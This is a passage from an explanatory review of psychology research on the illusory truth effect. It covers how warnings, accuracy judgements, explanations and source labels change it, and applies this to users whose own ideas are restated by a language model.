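Rating accuracy first also weakens the effect for news. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found a smaller effect among people who had done so. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 997 people in India, 1,184 in the Philippines and 239 content moderators. In all three groups, repetition made false COVID-19 headlines seem more accurate to people who had first rated how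 interesting the headlines were, but not to those who had first rated their accuracy.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports a corrected effect of 0.10 when participants judged truth at first exposure, with a confidence interval that included zero. The effect was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead and 0.47 when they only read or listened. Some of this difference may come from people repeating their first answer to stay consistent, a concern Henderson and colleagues raised.

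For someone who already believes their idea, a first judgement might do harm. The user who suspects the street lights would probably answer "true", and remembering that answer later would support the belief rather than test it. According to the meta-analysis, the referential theory suggests that judging a statement true may strengthen the links between its parts, while judging it false may weaken them. Repeated verdicts could also make the user's view more extreme, as happened to students in Downing and colleagues' written experiment when they kept choosing between two words.

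A written estimate might be safer. A user who writes down that they are 50 percent sure of an idea before the session and feels 60 percent sure afterwards can look for what justified the change. If the document contains only restatements, the change was not justified.

Thinking hard about a claim doesn't necessarily weaken the effect. Brashier and colleagues cite a result from Unkelbach and Rom in which relating statements to personal events produced a larger effect than the shallower task of reporting where the statements appeared on the screen. In the meta-analysis, the effect also tended to be larger when participants saw each statement for more than five seconds, although that result depended on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. A user who stops to compare each continuation with what they have seen in their own garden may therefore come to believe the idea more, unless they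 also ask whether it is true.

### Expecting falsehoods

A one-sentence warning can cut the effect by more than half if it comes before people read the claims. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, showed people 36 trivia claims and later asked them to rate these and 36 new ones. Some participants were told before reading that half of the claims were false. Others were told only before rating them, or not at all. The table shows how much more often participants rated repeated claims as true than new ones, in percentage points.

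| Experiment | Delay | No warning | Warning before the test only | Warning before first reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (220 people) | 3 to 6 days | 19 | – | 9 |
| 2 (282 people) | 20 minutes | 31 | 34 | 12 |
| 3 (404 people) | 20 minutes | – | 27 | 11 |

In the second and third experiments, the people in the last column heard the warning again before the test. In the third experiment, it made no difference whether the warning referred to "half" or "some" of the claims. Across all three experiments, the effect had a Cohen's d of 0.68 with an early warning, 1.55 with a warning only before the test, and 1.42 with none.

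Most experiments on the illusory truth effect either warn participants that some statements may be false or ask them to judge truth from the start. Jalbert and colleagues argue that the literature therefore underestimates how much repetition affects people who expect to read the truth. If they are right, estimates based on trivia experiments could be too low for a user who doesn't suspect falsehoods when an AI model restates their ideas.

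The meta-analysis does not confirm this. Its corrected effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance once the analysis allowed for other features of the studies. Only 204 of the 366 measurements had a clear record of whether participants had received such a warning. As a reviewer points out in the *Peer Review File*, many older papers leave this out. Warnings also overlap with truth judgements, since people who have to judge truth already suspect that some claims are false. Jalbert and colleagues assigned the warnings at random, so their experiments are better evidence on this question than a comparison between studies that differ in many ways.

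*Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* concludes that warnings reduce the gain from repetition and make people more sceptical as they read. By contrast, when the surrounding statements were blatantly false instead of blatantly true, people gave lower ratings to repeated and new statements alike. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes an experiment in which some students were told that the author had included obvious lies, and others that the author had written some statements with no regard for the truth. An early warning reduced the effect in both groups. The second description also fits a base model, which generates a likely continuation whether or not it is true.

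In Jalbert and colleagues' experiments, warned participants gave lower ratings to repeated claims, both true and false, and rated new claims about the same as unwarned participants did. They were no better at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers think that distrust leads people to consider alternatives as they read. For example, someone who reads that a triathlon starts with cycling may wonder whether it starts with swimming, and that possibility comes to mind again during the test.

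If this explanation is right, a user could get some of the benefit by thinking of the pesticide each time a passage blames the lamps. But a warning at the start of a session would come after the first exposure, which was the user's own thought, and the experiments found no benefit from late warnings. It could still make the user more critical of each new passage. A warning that the model can make mistakes may lead the user to doubt the detail about tired bees but not the theory about the lights, because the theory didn't come from the model.

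### Warnings about repetition itself

Explaining the illusory truth effect to people can help them resist it. In two experiments reported in *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) explained the effect to participants and asked them to prevent it. In the first, they told participants to consider whether they had already seen a statement during the experiment. According to Jalbert and colleagues' summary, a detailed explanation with specific instructions reduced the effect even when given just before the test, but a more general warning did not. The detailed explanation didn't remove the effect, though, and in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, Nadarevic and Ziegler describe the success of such warnings as limited.

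This would be the easiest measure for a user to apply late in a session, because it does not depend on the first exposure. The user would have to check whether each passage repeats their own idea. That is easy when the wording is close to the original, but harder when the idea returns in another form, such as a line in a beekeeper's notebook.

Wanting to be right does not seem to weaken the effect. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth is not a sure bet to accuracy* (2021) reports that the psychologist Nadia Brashier offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy, and the effect didn't change, even in a second experiment where she repeatedly reminded them of the bonus. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini cite another experiment, by Speckmann and Unkelbach, in which the effect persisted despite payment.

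### A speaker with a known bias

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people discount repetition from a source they have reason to distrust. Each participant first saw 60 product claims. Some had a red frame and the word "Advertising," others had a blue frame and the word "Study," and 12 had no source. Half of the participants saw 36 advertisements and 12 claims from studies, and the other half saw 12 advertisements and 36 claims from studies. The labels did not appear in the test phase.

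Among participants who only read the claims, the share of advertising did not reliably change the effect of repetition. Repeated claims labelled as advertising scored slightly lower than other repeated claims, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.052). Among participants who had judged truth at first exposure, the corresponding gap was small but statistically significant. A label may therefore have more effect when people use it to judge whether a claim is true than when they simply see it.

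This seems to conflict with Orchinik and colleagues' finding that repetition had less effect among mostly false headlines, possibly because advertising is biased but not always false. Bell and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, in which participants learned that every statement they had read was false and so treated fluency, the ease of processing a statement, as a sign of falsehood. A moderate reason for doubt may not change how people respond to a familiar claim.

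An advertiser may have independent knowledge of the product, but a language model that echoes its user adds no evidence, so a user who understands this has a better reason to ignore the echo than to ignore an advertisement. The results with advertising suggest that labeling the echo "generated from your own sentence" might still not make the claim less familiar, particularly if the user reads past the label. To weaken the effect, the user's understanding has to change how the claim feels weeks later, when the label is no longer in view.

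The meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that labels help. In an exploratory comparison, telling participants that a statement was false after they had read it reduced the effect, as did signs that its source was unreliable. Labels marking statements as false or disputed had no reliable influence, but only five measurements involved such labels, and the meta-analysis also cites work in which an explicit "false" label eliminated the effect. A label that marks a statement as a restatement of the user's idea is weaker than a "false" or "disputed" label, because it does not claim that the idea is wrong.

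### Who is susceptible, and do they know it?

People tend to underestimate how much repetition influences them. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 463 people. They read a description of a study in which participants would read 20 statements, then judge those and 20 new ones. They estimated what percentage of the old statements and of the new ones they would call true, and what percentage another participant would.

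The researchers looked for a bias blind spot, the tendency to see a bias in others more readily than in oneself. The first two experiments did not find statistically significant evidence of one, but the third, which had a larger sample, did. Participants in the third experiment also took the actual test after a two-day delay. They had underestimated the effect of repetition, especially on themselves, and their predictions were not significantly related to their scores.

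A user's confidence that restatements haven't influenced them is therefore only weak evidence that they haven't. Users might be even less likely to notice this influence when the theory is their own, because they can point to real reasons for believing it and may credit those reasons with any increase in confidence. This is a guess, because participants in these experiments made predictions about statements the researchers had supplied.

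Some people may nevertheless be right to think they are immune. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, tested 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another, five times each over 33 days. The effect was almost absent in some people and large in others, and these differences were stable. Nobody seemed to find repeated statements consistently less believable. This makes it more likely that chance produced many of the reversals among Lacassagne and colleagues' participants.

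De keersmaecker and colleagues collected 108,600 judgements, about 200 per person, and a shorter test would reveal much less about an individual. People's preference for fluency predicted their susceptibility only modestly, so a questionnaire could not easily replace the test. Someone whose ratings of trivia hardly change with repetition might still respond differently to their own theory, which they have a reason to want confirmed.
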